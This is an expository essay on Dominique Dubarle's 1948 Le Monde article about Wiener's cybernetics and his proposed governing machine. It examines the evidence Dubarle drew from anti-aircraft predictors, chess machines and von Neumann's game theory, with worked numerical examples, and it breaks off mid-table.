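# Dominique Dubarle's 1948 article on cybernetics and the machine à gouverner

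## Who was Dominique Dubarle, and what was he reviewing?

Dominique Dubarle was a Dominican friar who reviewed a new book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener in the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. The book was about cybernetics, the newly named study of control and communication in animals and machines. Dubarle spent most of the article on the big American calculating machines and their likeness to the nervous system. In the last third he described an idea of his own, a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. It would collect information about a society, forecast how people were likely to behave, and use the forecast to select the state's decisions. He thought such a machine was conceivable, though not in the near future, and he feared the kind of state it would produce.

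The headline translates as "A new science: cybernetics. Towards the governing machine…". Beneath it was the question of whether the mechanical manipulation of human reactions would one day create *le meilleur des mondes*. That is the French title of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

The article is easy to find today. *Le Monde* has it in its archive, and Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*, a biographical note from a French think-tank that republished part of the text, places it on page 3 of the paper. The journal *Culture Technique* reprinted it in issue 21 in 1990, and scholars usually cite that reprint, which has caused some confusion. Johnson (2014), in *‘French’ Cybernetics*, gives the journal's page numbers, 47–49, as the newspaper's, and has a different title, about a machine to govern the world. Pièces et main d’œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by a French group hostile to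 computerised administration, contains a full transcription. It has a few typing errors, such as "du Teste" for "du reste" and "cru moins" for "au moins", that a reader of French can easily correct.

### A logician in a newspaper

Dubarle (1907–1987) came from Biviers, a village in the Isère. He became a priest in 1931 and took his doctorate in philosophy and theology in 1933. In 1944 he became professor of philosophy at the Institut Catholique de Paris, where he was later dean of the faculty. He also taught at the Saulchoir, the Dominicans' house of studies. His training in mathematical logic and the philosophy of science prepared him to read Wiener. In 1948 he also published a study of the last philosophical work of Jean Cavaillès, a philosopher of mathematics whom the Germans had shot in 1944. He worked with the physicist Louis Leprince-Ringuet on problems in nuclear physics.

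The preface by Pièces et main d’œuvre calls Dubarle *Le Monde*'s "chroniqueur scientifique" (science columnist), but I would not rely on that description.

The same preface misnames another *Le Monde* contributor, Lucien Kalfon, as Louis, and no other account gives Dubarle such a post. IxTheo's library record, *Dubarle, Dominique 1907-1987*, lists him as a theologian and philosopher. Some years later, in *la bombe atomique n’est pas la pire menace !*, the interviewer André Parinaud introduced him as a professor of the philosophy of science. He was more likely an academic who wrote for the paper on a subject he knew.

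### The book and its two publishers

Wiener (1948) recounts in *Cybernetics* that he came to France in 1947 for a mathematical conference at Nancy, and that a colleague introduced him to Enrique Freymann of the Paris publisher Hermann, who asked him for a book on his new ideas. Neither Wiener nor Freymann expected it to sell. Wiener wrote *Cybernetics* in Mexico, where he was working with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, and according to Johnson he delivered the manuscript three months after meeting Freymann.

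The press of Wiener's own university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then heard of the arrangement. It opposed publication and tried to recover the rights, according to Triclot (2010) in *La machine à gouverner*, a study of Dubarle's article and its setting. The two sides agreed on a joint release, with Hermann keeping the international rights. The book came out on 22 October 1948 and was reprinted five times in six months. Although a French firm had commissioned it, the text was in English, and no French translation appeared until 2014. Until then, French readers who didn't know English had to rely on accounts like Dubarle's.

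His account was also very early. Triclot counts it as the first French exposition of cybernetics. *Scientific American* and *Newsweek* had covered the book in November, and *Time* did so on 27 December, one day before Dubarle's article appeared in *Le Monde*. Dubarle judged the new machines probably more important than nuclear energy and the atomic bomb, but the Marxist journalist Jacques Bergier had already made a similar comparison in April 1948. Segal (2009) quotes it in *Programmer un pays*, from a piece by Bergier on Soviet plans to automate industry.

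### What cybernetics meant

Wiener formed the word "cybernetics" from the Greek for steersman. The English "governor", which is also the name of the device that regulates an engine's speed, comes from the same Greek word through Latin. Wiener chose the name partly in honour of James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper on governors. He did not know that the physicist André-Marie Ampère had used *cybernétique* for the science of government in 1834, more than a century before Dubarle's article.

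The central idea of the field is feedback, the use of an action's measured result to correct the next action. Wiener's example is picking up a pencil. The nervous system keeps track of how far the hand still is from the pencil and moves the hand to reduce that distance, without the person deciding which muscles to contract. A ship's steering engine works on the same principle. If the correction is too strong or comes too late, the rudder overshoots, the next correction sends it too far the other way, and the swings can grow until the mechanism breaks down. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether patients ever showed anything like this. He immediately described purpose tremor, often associated with injury to the cerebellum, in which a patient reaching for an object overshoots and the hand swings back and forth uncontrollably.

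Two more terms matter for Dubarle's argument. An anti-aircraft predictor is a device that estimates where an aircraft will be when a shell reaches it. A game, as the mathematician John von Neumann used the term, is a situation with stated rules in which each player's result depends on the choices of all players.

### The machines of 1948

Dubarle described machines that filled more than a hundred square metres and could work out a shell's trajectory in thirty seconds, a job that would take a skilled human calculator at least two days. Such machines existed in the United States. Wiener names wartime projects at Harvard, the Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground and the University of Pennsylvania, home of the ENIAC (1945). These were enormous calculators. A modern computer also holds its program in memory, so it can take on a new kind of task when someone loads new instructions. The first of these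 to run was probably the Manchester prototype, in June 1948.

France had none. Louis Couffignal led its main project. He had toured the American sites and returned convinced that their designers were taking the wrong approach. He planned a machine laid out like an office of human calculators, with several operations running in parallel and no large memory or stored program. The project failed in 1952.

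Dubarle almost certainly relied on published sources. Triclot traces his technical information to Wiener's book and to a few articles that Couffignal and two colleagues had published in the magazine *Atomes* in 1947 and 1948. The reading device for the blind, the predictor and the chess machine in Dubarle's article come from Wiener, while the machines for searching libraries and running a postal-cheque office come from Couffignal. French engineers already associated computing with administration, whereas Wiener had come to the subject through gunnery and physiology.

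### Wiener's doubts about society

On the use of his methods in social questions Wiener was discouraging, and he said so twice, in the introduction and again in the eighth chapter. (The second edition of 1961 reprints these parts with corrections. Its chapters on learning machines and brain waves are additions, which Dubarle could not have read.)

Friends pressed Wiener to be more hopeful about what cybernetics could do for society. He belonged to a group of mathematicians, engineers, physiologists and social scientists who met regularly in New York with support from the Macy Foundation. Two of its anthropologists, Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead, urged him to devote much of his energy to the social side of cybernetics. He agreed that communication binds a society together and that feedback occurs throughout its affairs, but not that cybernetic methods would do society much good any time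 soon.

His first reason concerns data and follows from his theory of forecasting. Suppose x(t) is a quantity that varies over time, such as the position of an aircraft, and a forecaster wants to predict its value a short time h ahead. He looks for an operation on the past values of x whose result, y(t), makes the average of (x(t + h) − y(t))² as small as possible. Wiener and Bigelow could solve this problem explicitly if they knew the statistics of the series, but learning those statistics requires a long record made under roughly constant conditions.

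Social statistics rarely cover long periods under constant conditions. Wiener argued that there was little use in lengthening a run by pooling economic figures for steel from before and after the Bessemer process, or for rubber from before and after the spread of the motor car, because the conditions behind the numbers had changed. He compared this to widening a lens, which gains nothing if the glass is uneven. With short runs, much depends on expert judgment, and he thought the human sciences a very poor place to try out new mathematics.

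In the eighth chapter, Wiener also argues that the exact sciences succeed where the scientist and the phenomenon barely affect each other. An astronomer cannot disturb a star, and a physicist is too large compared with molecules to care about anything except their average behaviour. A social scientist has neither advantage. Anthropologists change the communities they visit, and "An investigation of the stock market is likely to upset the stock market." Wiener concludes that results in the social sciences will never be good to more than a very few decimal places. He does not want anyone to neglect these sciences, but he calls the social hopes that some friends have built on his book "considerable, and I think false". He thinks these friends went from believing that a science of social control was necessary to believing that it was possible.

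The same chapter also discusses stability. Living bodies keep their temperature and chemistry within narrow limits by feedback, a capacity that physiologists call homeostasis. Wiener finds remarkably little of it in large societies. Many Americans believed that free competition supplied it, but Wiener replies that the market is a game in which "there is no homeostasis whatever." He draws on the theory of games that von Neumann had developed with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In that theory, a game with two players often has a definite line of play, but when there are many players, they form coalitions, groups that choose their moves together, and these seldom settle into any one arrangement. Someone can usually gain by breaking an agreement, and Wiener sees the resulting betrayals as a fair picture of business, diplomacy and war.

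Wiener called von Neumann's ideal player, who is completely intelligent and completely ruthless, "an abstraction and a perversion of the facts". Real games mix knaves with fools, and the fools are predictable enough for advertisers and political parties to exploit with the help of opinion polls and radio ratings. This is the closest the book comes to Dubarle's theme, but the manipulators here are people with survey data rather than a state with a machine. Wiener adds that they are far from perfect at it, since no one is wholly a fool or wholly a knave. Small communities are fairly stable because neighbours have to keep living together. In large ones the rich control the press and the radio, and he considered that control the most damaging influence on social stability.

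Wiener's *Cybernetics* does not describe a governing machine. Hobbes's Leviathan, the sovereign state pictured as a giant made up of lesser men, appears once, as an example of an organisation composed of smaller ones. The chess machine appears in a closing note, and Wiener draws no political lesson from it. His warnings about automation concern factories and jobs. He expects machines to devalue the human brain in its simpler and more routine decisions, though the skilled administrator may survive. His political fear was that the new techniques would give more power to people who already had too much.

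Hardly any of this reached the readers of *Le Monde*. Dubarle's article doesn't mention the short runs of statistics or the false hopes of Wiener's friends. It called the book extraordinary and presented Wiener as one of the principal makers of the great calculating machines. That was generous, since Wiener himself claimed only to have sent the government's science adviser Vannevar Bush a memorandum in 1940, recommending fast electronic machines that would count in binary and run without human intervention, and he admitted that it led to no immediate project. Dubarle had his own reservations about predicting what people will do, but he introduced the idea of a machine for the whole of politics by writing that "nothing today prevents us from thinking of it".

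Dubarle ended the article by proposing that the teams working on cybernetics take on "a few serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher curious about these matters". They had already done so, as Wiener's introduction names the anthropologists Bateson and Mead and the philosopher F. S. C. Northrop among the members of the New York group.

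## How was the governing machine supposed to work?

Dubarle imagined the governing machine entirely from machines that engineers had built or hoped to build. It was to do for a whole society what those machines did for a gun crew or a chess player. He relied on two of them, the anti-aircraft predictor and the chess machine, as evidence that a governing machine was possible. The predictor had been used in war by 1948, but Wiener's chess machine was still only a sketch.

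### From calculators to information machines

The article starts with the American calculators, which could do millions of additions or multiplications of twenty-digit numbers in a very short time and chain them together without help. A machine might take a few days to solve some physics equations that would take a trained team years. Dubarle thought the new machines were as far ahead of ordinary calculating tools as an automatic lathe is of a locksmith's file.

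Dubarle then said that calculators were only the most advanced type in a larger family of machines, and described five others. Researchers were working on a device that would let blind people read print by ear instead of using Braille. They were also studying automatic bibliography, which would search the world's libraries on any question. Forecasting machines were already directing anti-aircraft fire. A machine might run a postal-cheque centre and respond correctly to every situation that arose there, and even a machine for managing a bank did not seem impossible. Finally, one could conceive "without too many complications" of a machine that played chess.

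In Pièces et main d'œuvre's transcription, Dubarle describes all of these machines as "for gathering and working up information", which may result in a decision as well as knowledge. Each machine collects data, works methodically on a definite problem until it reaches a solution, and carries out the solution if necessary. Triclot considers this description well ahead of its time. Historians of computing now make the same distinction between older machines, which calculated, and computers, which process information.

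One condition is that the problem be definite. A postal-cheque centre has a definite problem because its rules already determine what counts as a correct entry. It is less clear that a government has one before someone decides what the government is for.

The library machine has a related difficulty, which Dubarle could have found in the book he was reviewing. In it, Wiener discusses mechanical aids for searching large bodies of material, an idea he credits to Vannevar Bush. He thought they could be useful, but that no machine could find a book under an unfamiliar heading unless a person had already recognized that the heading was relevant to the book. A machine that collects facts about a society would face the same limit, since somebody has to choose the categories first.

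### The comparison with the nervous system

Dubarle next explains how an electronic calculator works. A programme unit feeds the problem into the machine, and special wiring connects the parts it requires. The machine represents numbers in binary, with a pulse in a circuit for 1 and no pulse for 0. Relays combine the pulses according to fixed rules, memory units store partial results for later use, and control units monitor the details.

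He then translates this into physiology. The units that first register the data correspond to nerve endings, which also either fire or do not. The circuits correspond to neurons, the relays to synapses, the local control units to ganglia, and memory and general direction to the central nervous system. Much of this comes from Wiener, who had written that the all-or-none discharge of a neuron is precisely analogous to the choice of a binary digit. *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an excerpt from the introduction to the same book, describes the fast computer as "an ideal central nervous system" for automatic control. Photoelectric cells or thermometers could supply its input, and motors could carry out its output.

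Dubarle extends the comparison between machine and mind to mental illness. A blown circuit gives a wrong answer, and a fault in the control circuits can disorganise a whole section of the machine. An error in the programme can produce what he calls a real madness, in which the machine races through absurd work until somebody corrects it. He does not mention this danger again when he discusses the machine that would run a state.

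Dubarle says that twenty of these circuits together can represent numbers of twenty digits. This is true of binary digits, which give numbers up to 1,048,575, but it could have misled a careful reader because the twenty-digit numbers in his opening paragraph were presumably decimal. Each of those would need 67 such circuits in pure binary.

A more serious gap, in Triclot's view, is that Dubarle missed the universal machine, the idea that separates a computer from a calculator. The British mathematician Alan Turing had described it in 1936 as a single machine that can do the work of any calculating machine, given the right instructions. Dubarle comes closest to this idea when he mentions, in a parenthesis, that a machine can change its own wiring partway through a job if the programme calls for it. His list of machines also mixes digital devices with analogue ones such as the predictor, which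 worked with continuously varying quantities. Triclot concludes that Dubarle was imagining a vastly extended version of the punched-card equipment that offices already used.

Dubarle's sources help to explain this. In one of the *Atomes* articles that he probably drew on, Couffignal argued that designers could avoid the whole problem of memory by organising the calculations well.

A governing machine would have to sort reports, make forecasts and compare decisions. Dubarle assigned each of these jobs to a separate machine and never explained how one apparatus could do all three. A universal machine could do them by running different programs.

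### The steps of the governing machine

Dubarle then turns to the "rational conduct of human processes", which he calls one of the most fascinating prospects of the new science. He means in particular the processes of large groups that seem to show some statistical regularity, such as economic life and changes in public opinion. His argument needs only the trait he had found in all his machines, that they gather information and use it to direct an action, and doesn't really need the comparison with nerves. If one machine can use information about an aircraft to direct a gun, perhaps another can use information about a market to direct a policy.

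He describes the procedure in a pair of questions to the reader, and adds the choice of a decision in the following paragraph. Put in order, the steps are these:

1. The machine collects information of a particular type, for instance on production and the market.
2. It takes account of people's average psychology and of the measures that the government could take at that moment.
3. It works out how the situation is most likely to develop.
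4. It determines, "at least within certain limits", the most favourable decision.

Because the available measures enter at step 2, the machine must estimate what would follow from each one. A single forecast that ignored the government's own actions would not help it choose a measure. Dubarle doesn't say how to measure average psychology, or how finely the machine would divide the population before averaging.

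In the second of his two questions, Dubarle extends the procedure from the economy to everything a state decides. He considers both a world of several states and a single government ruling the planet. He calls the second case "apparently much simpler" but gives no reason. Presumably a world government would not have to guess foreign rivals' plans, and its information would not stop at a border. But it would have to keep track of everyone alive, and Dubarle himself lists the amount of information to collect and process quickly among the very serious problems that remained.

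It is unclear whether Dubarle wanted the machine to advise politicians or replace them. He writes that it might come to *suppléer* (make up for) "the now obvious inadequacy" of political leaders and their usual institutions, "for good or ill, who knows?" He had used the same verb for the reading device, which makes up for a missing sense. This comparison suggests the machine would help a government that could not see well enough by itself. But if the machine covered "the whole system of political decisions", its users would have little to do except obey it, and Triclot takes Dubarle to be describing the complete mechanisation of political choice.

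Dubarle's procedure leaves out feedback, and he never explains the idea, although it was central to the book he was reviewing. His machine forecasts and then decides, but he doesn't say that it should measure the result of its last decision and correct the next one. This omission makes the task look harder than it needs to be. A ship's steering engine does not have to forecast the load on the rudder, because it keeps correcting the rudder's position. A government that measured the effects of its policies every week and adjusted the policies accordingly could also manage with weaker forecasts, although late or excessive corrections might cause the swings that Wiener described.

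### Probable values and a worked example

Dubarle says that human affairs allow only probable values, not the exact and certain ones used in a calculation. Any machine that deals with them must therefore adopt "the style of probabilistic thought" instead of the exact, deterministic reasoning of the calculators of his day. He thought this made the task much more complicated but not impossible.

Moatti (2017), in *Vocabulaire et controverses autour de la cybernétique et du transhumain, années 1960-1970*, finds a striking similarity between this passage and the philosopher Cynthia Fleury's 2014 warning about a new dogma that treats probability as the only relevant basis for a decision, though he grants that Dubarle's tone was less alarmed. But Fleury was objecting to a habit of mind, while Dubarle was stating a technical requirement that the machine treat uncertain facts about people as uncertain,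 since it would otherwise go wrong.

Dubarle did not work through an example, but suppose that a government fears a bread shortage. The machine collects figures on the harvest, the stocks at the mills and the price of grain. From past behaviour, it estimates how many farmers hold back their grain when they expect a better price, and how many households buy extra flour when they hear of a shortage. The government can release grain from its reserve, cap the price, or do nothing. For each option, the machine calculates the chances of no shortage, a mild one and a severe one.

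To compare the measures it also needs a scale of harm. Say that no shortage counts as 0, a mild one as 4 and a severe one as 10, and that each measure has a cost of its own on the same scale. The expected loss of a measure is then its cost plus the average harm, with each harm weighted by its probability:

expected loss = cost + 4 × P(mild) + 10 × P(severe)

With some invented figures, the results look like this:

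| Measure | No shortage | Mild | Severe | Cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 | 4.6 |
| Release grain | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2 | 4.2 |
| Cap the price | 50% | 20% | 30% | 1 | 4.8 |

By this rule the government should release the grain. But Dubarle wrote only of the "most probable" developments, and a machine built literally to that description would consider only the most likely outcome of each measure. Under a price cap, that outcome is no shortage, at a cost of 1, which beats releasing grain at a cost of 2. The machine would then recommend the cap, even though the cap carries the same risk of a severe shortage as doing nothing. So besides using probabilities, the designer has to decide how the machine should treat unlikely outcomes, which may matter most.

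The choice depends just as much on the scale of harm. If officials valued the grain reserve slightly more and rated the harm of releasing it at 3 instead of 2, the expected loss would rise to 5.2 and doing nothing would become the best course, even though no fact about farmers or households had changed. Dubarle writes as if the machine could discover the most favourable decision, but that decision depends partly on a judgment that someone has to give the machine beforehand, and he does not say who.

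### The anti-aircraft predictor as evidence

Dubarle offers the anti-aircraft predictor as "a proof" that a machine can forecast under uncertainty. The problem is to find a pilot's most probable position at a given later moment, when the gunners know his type of aircraft and his course for some time back, and he knows that guns are firing at him. Najafi and Galison (2003) note in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, an interview with the historian of science Peter Galison, that the success of Wiener's own project depended partly on the type of enemy he imagined at the controls.

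Wiener imagined a pilot with limited room for manoeuvre. Too sharp a turn at high speed would knock the pilot unconscious and might break up the aircraft. Even after he moves the controls, the aircraft takes time to leave its old path. Under the strain of combat, he will probably also fall back on his training. The forecast of his path therefore rests largely on physics and training. The gunners would have little hope of hitting a pilot who could use his chances as cleverly as a good poker player. A farmer who decides to hold back his grain is under no such physical constraint and can change his mind overnight.

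The wartime machines did work. *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a doctoral thesis on the history of control engineering (Mindell, 1996), describes their use against the V-1, the German flying bomb, in the summer of 1944. The batteries defending London used a tracking radar, an electrical predictor from Bell Telephone Laboratories called the M-9, and shells with a miniature radar that set them off near the target. Between 18 June and 17 July the automated guns shot down 343 flying bombs, about 10 per cent of the attack. The batteries then moved to the coast, where they could fire freely over the Channel, and by the end of August they had shot down another 1,286, or 34 per cent of the attack in that period.

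Hitting a V-1 was hard. At 380 miles an hour it covered about 170 metres a second, or 1.7 kilometres during a ten-second shell flight, and a shell with an ordinary time fuze had to burst within about ten metres to do any damage. The guns' success is weak support for Dubarle, though, because the V-1 had no pilot to react to the shells and the new fuze let the guns succeed with a less exact forecast. The machines also still needed people. Engineers from Bell Laboratories complained that the operators had to choose between too many sources of data, and the operators had to track by hand when radar echoes from the ground interfered.

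Wiener's predictor is closer to what Dubarle had in mind, because it was meant to exploit statistical regularities in the way aircraft flew. He and Bigelow worked on it under a government contract from December 1940. Their first design followed smooth curves well, but a sudden corner in the flight path made it oscillate violently. They based their second design on the statistical relation between an aircraft's past and future positions, and demonstrated it to the officials in charge in July 1942. One of them, the Bell Laboratories mathematician George Stibitz, tried it himself and said it felt like having his mind read. Warren Weaver, who ran the programme, wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle."

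According to Mindell, the mathematics for predicting a target's path assumed a very long record of its past movement, but the gunners had only a few seconds of tracking before they needed a prediction. Wiener later made much the same objection to social statistics, that the records were too short.

The predictor also minimized the average squared error, which isn't what gunners care about. Suppose one predictor always misses by 12 metres, and another is exactly right half the time and misses by 30 metres the other half. The first has a much lower average squared error (144 square metres, against 450), but only the second ever brings down an aircraft.

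When the officials compared the predictors on recorded flight paths, Wiener's did only slightly better than a far simpler design by Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories. Bigelow himself had concluded that the statistical method had no practical use in gunnery at that time, and the project ended in January 1943. Wiener thought, with good reason, that the trial was too small. It used only two flight paths, and he wanted ten or a hundred. His theory became a foundation of post-war work on estimation and control, but it did not produce the anti-aircraft successes of 1944, since engineers had designed the M-9 and its radar well before he had his result. Dubarle could have learned some of this from *Cybernetics*, where Wiener reports that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special equipment for predicting curved flight.

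Dubarle claimed only that forecasting was possible in theory, and the predictor supports that claim. It shows that a machine can use imperfect measurements to make a useful forecast, a few seconds ahead, for one object that obeys known laws of motion. The wartime record provides very little evidence that a machine could forecast how people respond when they have a real choice, which is the part of the forecast that would matter most in government.

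### The chess machine as evidence

A forecast alone isn't enough to decide what to do, so Dubarle also needed evidence that a machine can find the most favourable decision. He wrote that the possibility of machines that play games "is enough to establish" this.

The chess machine that Wiener sketched goes through all its own legal moves, all the opponent's possible replies, and so on for two or three moves ahead. It gives each resulting position a value. Checkmating the opponent has the highest value, being checkmated has the lowest, and losing or capturing a piece falls in between, at roughly the value a good player would give it. The machine then works backwards. Looking one move ahead, it values each of its moves by the worst position that the opponent's reply could produce, and it plays the move with the highest value. If move A could lead to a position worth +3 or −5, depending on the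 reply, its value is −5. If move B could lead to 0 or +1, its value is 0, so the machine plays B.

The number of positions to examine grows very quickly as the machine looks further ahead. If each position offers about thirty legal moves, looking two moves ahead for both sides requires examining about 810,000 positions, and looking three moves ahead requires about 729 million. A machine that examined a thousand positions a second would need about fourteen minutes for the first search and more than eight days for the second.

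Dubarle describes a stronger chess machine than Wiener did. He says that it would play better than any player of average strength, would never miss a mate in three, and would defeat any plan that relied on foreseeing four or five successive moves. Wiener also thought it would find a mate in two or three. Dubarle may have reached four or five by counting both sides' moves, since two or three moves each make four to six in all. But Wiener expected the machine to beat only stupid or careless players and "almost certainly lose" to a careful player of any real skill. He added that it might play as well as most of the human race, but that comparison included all the people who play badly.

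Neither overestimated how well machines would play chess. In the 1961 edition, Wiener reported that machines already played "a very fair amateur chess", and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Wiener also pointed out that a machine with fixed values responds in the same way whenever the same position comes up, so a trick that beats it once will beat it every time. The remedy was a machine that reviewed its past games and changed its values accordingly. At draughts, an easier game, a program of this kind could beat its own programmer after ten to twenty hours of learning.

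Governing differs from chess in ways that improving the machine's play would not remove. A chess machine has the exact position of every piece and can list every legal move for both sides. Most importantly, the rules define winning. Wiener could take the value of a lost bishop from good players because they more or less agree on it, and because the machine can check its values against the results of its games. People do not agree in the same way on how much unemployment a country should accept to keep prices steady, and no final result would show which party had been right. A machine could still find the best decision for a government that had already fixed its aims, but it could not show that those aims were good.

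Dubarle's two pieces of evidence also rest on conflicting assumptions about people. The predictor uses statistics about the pilot's behaviour and is designed to be right on average. The chess machine assumes that the other player will find the most damaging reply, and it chooses the move whose worst outcome is least harmful. Applied to the bread shortage, the chess machine's rule would compare only the severe outcome of each measure, which is 10 for doing nothing, 12 for releasing grain and 11 for a price cap. By this rule the government should do nothing, but the averages favour a different choice. A governing machine would need a way to determine when to treat citizens as a statistical mass and when to treat them as players with plans of their own. Dubarle chose to treat them as players, using mathematics he borrowed from von Neumann.

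## What did Dubarle take from von Neumann's theory of games, and does his conclusion follow?

Dubarle compares the human affairs that governments manage to games in von Neumann's sense, except that their rules are incomplete, the players are fairly numerous and the data are varied. The governing machine would make the state "the shrewdest player on each particular level" and "the sole supreme coordinator of all the partial decisions". If science could deliver these "enormous privileges", the state could force any other player, in any circumstances, to choose between "almost immediate ruin" and "cooperation according to the plan", "merely by playing the game, without outside violence". He adds that lovers of the *meilleur des mondes* have plenty to dream about.

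In the first of those phrases, "player" translates *meneur*, someone who leads the play. Dubarle may have been thinking more of parties, firms and unions than of individual voters. But he applies the dilemma to *tout joueur*, every player, and so to ordinary citizens as well.

Dubarle mentions von Neumann but no specific theorem, and he doesn't explain how shrewdness and coordination would give the state the power to ruin people. According to Triclot, he later took part, in the early 1960s, in a seminar on the mathematics of political and strategic problems led by Georges Guilbaud, who had introduced game theory to France. Whether Dubarle's 1948 conclusion follows depends on what von Neumann had proved by then.

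### Strategies and the minimax theorem

Von Neumann presented his first results on games at Göttingen in December 1926 and published them as *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928). The paper, which Kjeldsen (2001) goes through step by step in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, asks how one of several players should play to get the best possible result. Von Neumann's idea of a game was broad. It included both roulette and chess, and he thought that any event could count as a game if one looked at its effects on the people involved, provided they acted freely. Dubarle's comparison of politics to a game is therefore consistent with von Neumann's idea.

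The definition is strict, however. A description of a game must list every chance event with its probabilities, every choice that a player makes, what each player knows when choosing, and what everyone gains or loses at the end. In the 1928 paper, the gains and losses always add up to zero.

A strategy is a complete plan that covers every situation a player might face. Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, uses chess to show how large such a plan would be. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies to each, so a diagram of the game already contains 421 points after one move by each side. Nobody could write down all the strategies for chess, but the concept simplifies the mathematics. One can imagine that each player picks a strategy at the start, without knowing the others' choices, and the rest of the game is then mechanical.

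Take two players, and let g(x, y) be what the first receives when he picks strategy x and his opponent picks y. His opponent loses the same amount. If the opponent knew x in advance, which von Neumann noted would be against the rules, he would choose the y that makes g smallest. A cautious first player therefore chooses the x with the best worst case, and can be sure of at least

max over x of (min over y of g(x, y)).

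This is his security level, the result he can guarantee whatever the other player does. Wiener's chess machine chose its moves by the same rule. Similarly, the opponent can limit the first player to at most the minimum over y of the maximum over x.

These two numbers may be far apart. Forgó's example is a penalty kick, with invented figures for the goals that a kicker would score in ten attempts:

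| Kicker aims | Keeper goes right | Keeper stays | Keeper goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Middle | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Left | 9 | 8 | 5 |

A kicker who always aims right can be sure of only 5 goals in ten kicks, and a keeper who always stays in the middle can be sure of conceding no more than 8. If the kicker chooses at random, aiming right or left with probability 0.416 each and at the middle with probability 0.168, he averages about 7.2 goals whatever the keeper does. The keeper can hold him to that average by using the same probabilities.

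The minimax theorem establishes that this always works. In any game with two players, a finite number of strategies and gains that sum to zero, let h(p, q) be the first player's average gain when the two players choose their strategies with probabilities p and q. Then

max over p of (min over q of h(p, q)) = min over q of (max over p of h(p, q)).

This shared number is the value of the game. Each player can secure it without any help or goodwill from the other.

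The theorem limits what the state could gain by being the shrewdest player. A brilliant player gets exactly the value of the game against an opponent who plays the safe strategy, and so does a competent one. Being shrewder helps only when the opponent makes mistakes.

Triclot reads Dubarle's passage as describing a system that nobody can escape, because only the machine has all the data and enough computing power, and so it is always right. This describes Dubarle's fear well, and the fear has some basis. The theorem proves that a safe strategy exists, but most people could not work one out for a game as complicated as chess, let alone an economy, and the machine could exploit their mistakes. Still, a citizen who does have a safe strategy is no worse off for facing a machine with more computing power.

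### Matching pennies with the state watching

The simplest case is matching pennies. A citizen and the state each put down a coin, heads or tails. If the coins match, the citizen pays the state one unit. If they differ, the state pays the citizen one unit.

Suppose the citizen shows heads with probability p. His average gain is 1 − 2p if the state shows heads, and 2p − 1 if it shows tails. One of these is negative unless p is exactly one half, when both are zero, so tossing his coin guarantees him an average gain of zero.

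The state can know that he is tossing the coin, and even the exact odds, and still not beat him. Dubarle's machine was to work from average psychology and statistical regularities, from which it could learn a person's habits but not the result of the next toss. If the citizen shows heads 60 per cent of the time, the state can show heads every time and win 0.2 a round on average. Many people probably have such habits. Eliaz and Rubinstein (2011), in *Edgar Allan Poe's riddle*, found that framing has a significant influence on repeated games of matching pennies. The framing included whether the experimenters called a player "a guesser", which did not change the stakes. A state that studied how people play could expect to win a little from many of them.

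To win every time, the state has to see the coin before making its own move. It then always matches, and the citizen's result falls from 0 to −1. If the state reads a fairly tossed coin correctly with probability r, the citizen gets 1 − 2r a round on average. When the state is right three times out of four, he loses an average of half a unit a round.

A game's definition includes what each player knows, so a state that looks at the coin is playing a different game from one that guesses. Dubarle's phrase "merely by playing the game" obscures this change. The state would get its advantage from surveillance and could match the coins without any calculation.

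How much the citizen loses by being watched also depends on the game. If the goalkeeper always knew where a penalty taker was aiming, the taker would still score 5 out of 10 penalties, down from 7.2. A person who has an option that is safe whatever the opponent does would lose nothing.

### What everyone else can do to one person

Dubarle's politics has many players, so he needed the later theory, which von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944 in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They start from the fact that players can combine. For any coalition S, they suppose that its members act as one player and that everyone else acts as a single opposing player. The game then has two sides, and the minimax theorem gives the amount, v(S), that S can secure. For a single player i, v({i}) is what he can secure when everyone else has combined against him.

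If the state coordinates everybody except i, it can reduce his payoff to v({i}) but no lower, because he has a strategy that secures v({i}) whatever the others do. The ruin Dubarle describes therefore follows only if v({i}) is already ruinous.

In a bread shortage, a farmer who has his own grain, water and firewood can live badly for a long time without anybody's cooperation. A baker has to buy flour and sell bread, and he would be out of business within weeks if everyone refused to deal with him. A state with a governing machine could therefore ruin the baker but only impoverish the farmer. The outcome depends on how much each of them relies on other people, as it did long before there were computers.

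The value v({i}) also determines how much the state must offer a player to cooperate. In the 1944 theory, as Forgó explains, no acceptable division gives a player less than he could secure alone. If the baker would be ruined alone, the state needs to offer him only slightly more than ruin to make accepting the better choice. "Cooperation according to the plan" could then be nearly as bad as refusing. If he has savings or another trade, the state has to offer more.

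Dubarle's phrase "without outside violence" is less clear. Von Neumann and Morgenstern describe the rules of the economic game as the physical laws behind it. On that definition, sending the police is a possible move, so violence would be part of the game. Dubarle presumably had narrower rules in mind, under which the state buys, sells, sets prices and grants permits. Under those rules, the state could indeed ruin the baker by refusing him an allocation of flour.

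### Two citizens against the state

So far, everyone else has sided with the state. The three-player majority game in the 1944 book shows why the state cannot count on this. Each player names one of the other two. If two players name each other, the third pays them 1, which they share. Otherwise nobody pays. A player left alone gets −1, so v({i}) = −1 for each player, while any pair can secure +1.

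Suppose the players are the state and two citizens, Anne and Paul. If the state and Anne name each other, Paul loses 1. This looks like a small version of Dubarle's dilemma, with Anne cooperating and Paul ruined. But Anne and Paul can name each other just as easily, and then the state loses 1. The rules don't favour the state, and a powerful computer would not help it in a game this simple.

An alliance with the state isn't secure either, because the players can also bargain over the shares. Consider three possible outcomes:

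| Alliance | State | Anne | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and Anne | +0.75 | +0.25 | −1 |
| Anne and Paul | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| State and Paul | +0.3 | −1 | +0.7 |

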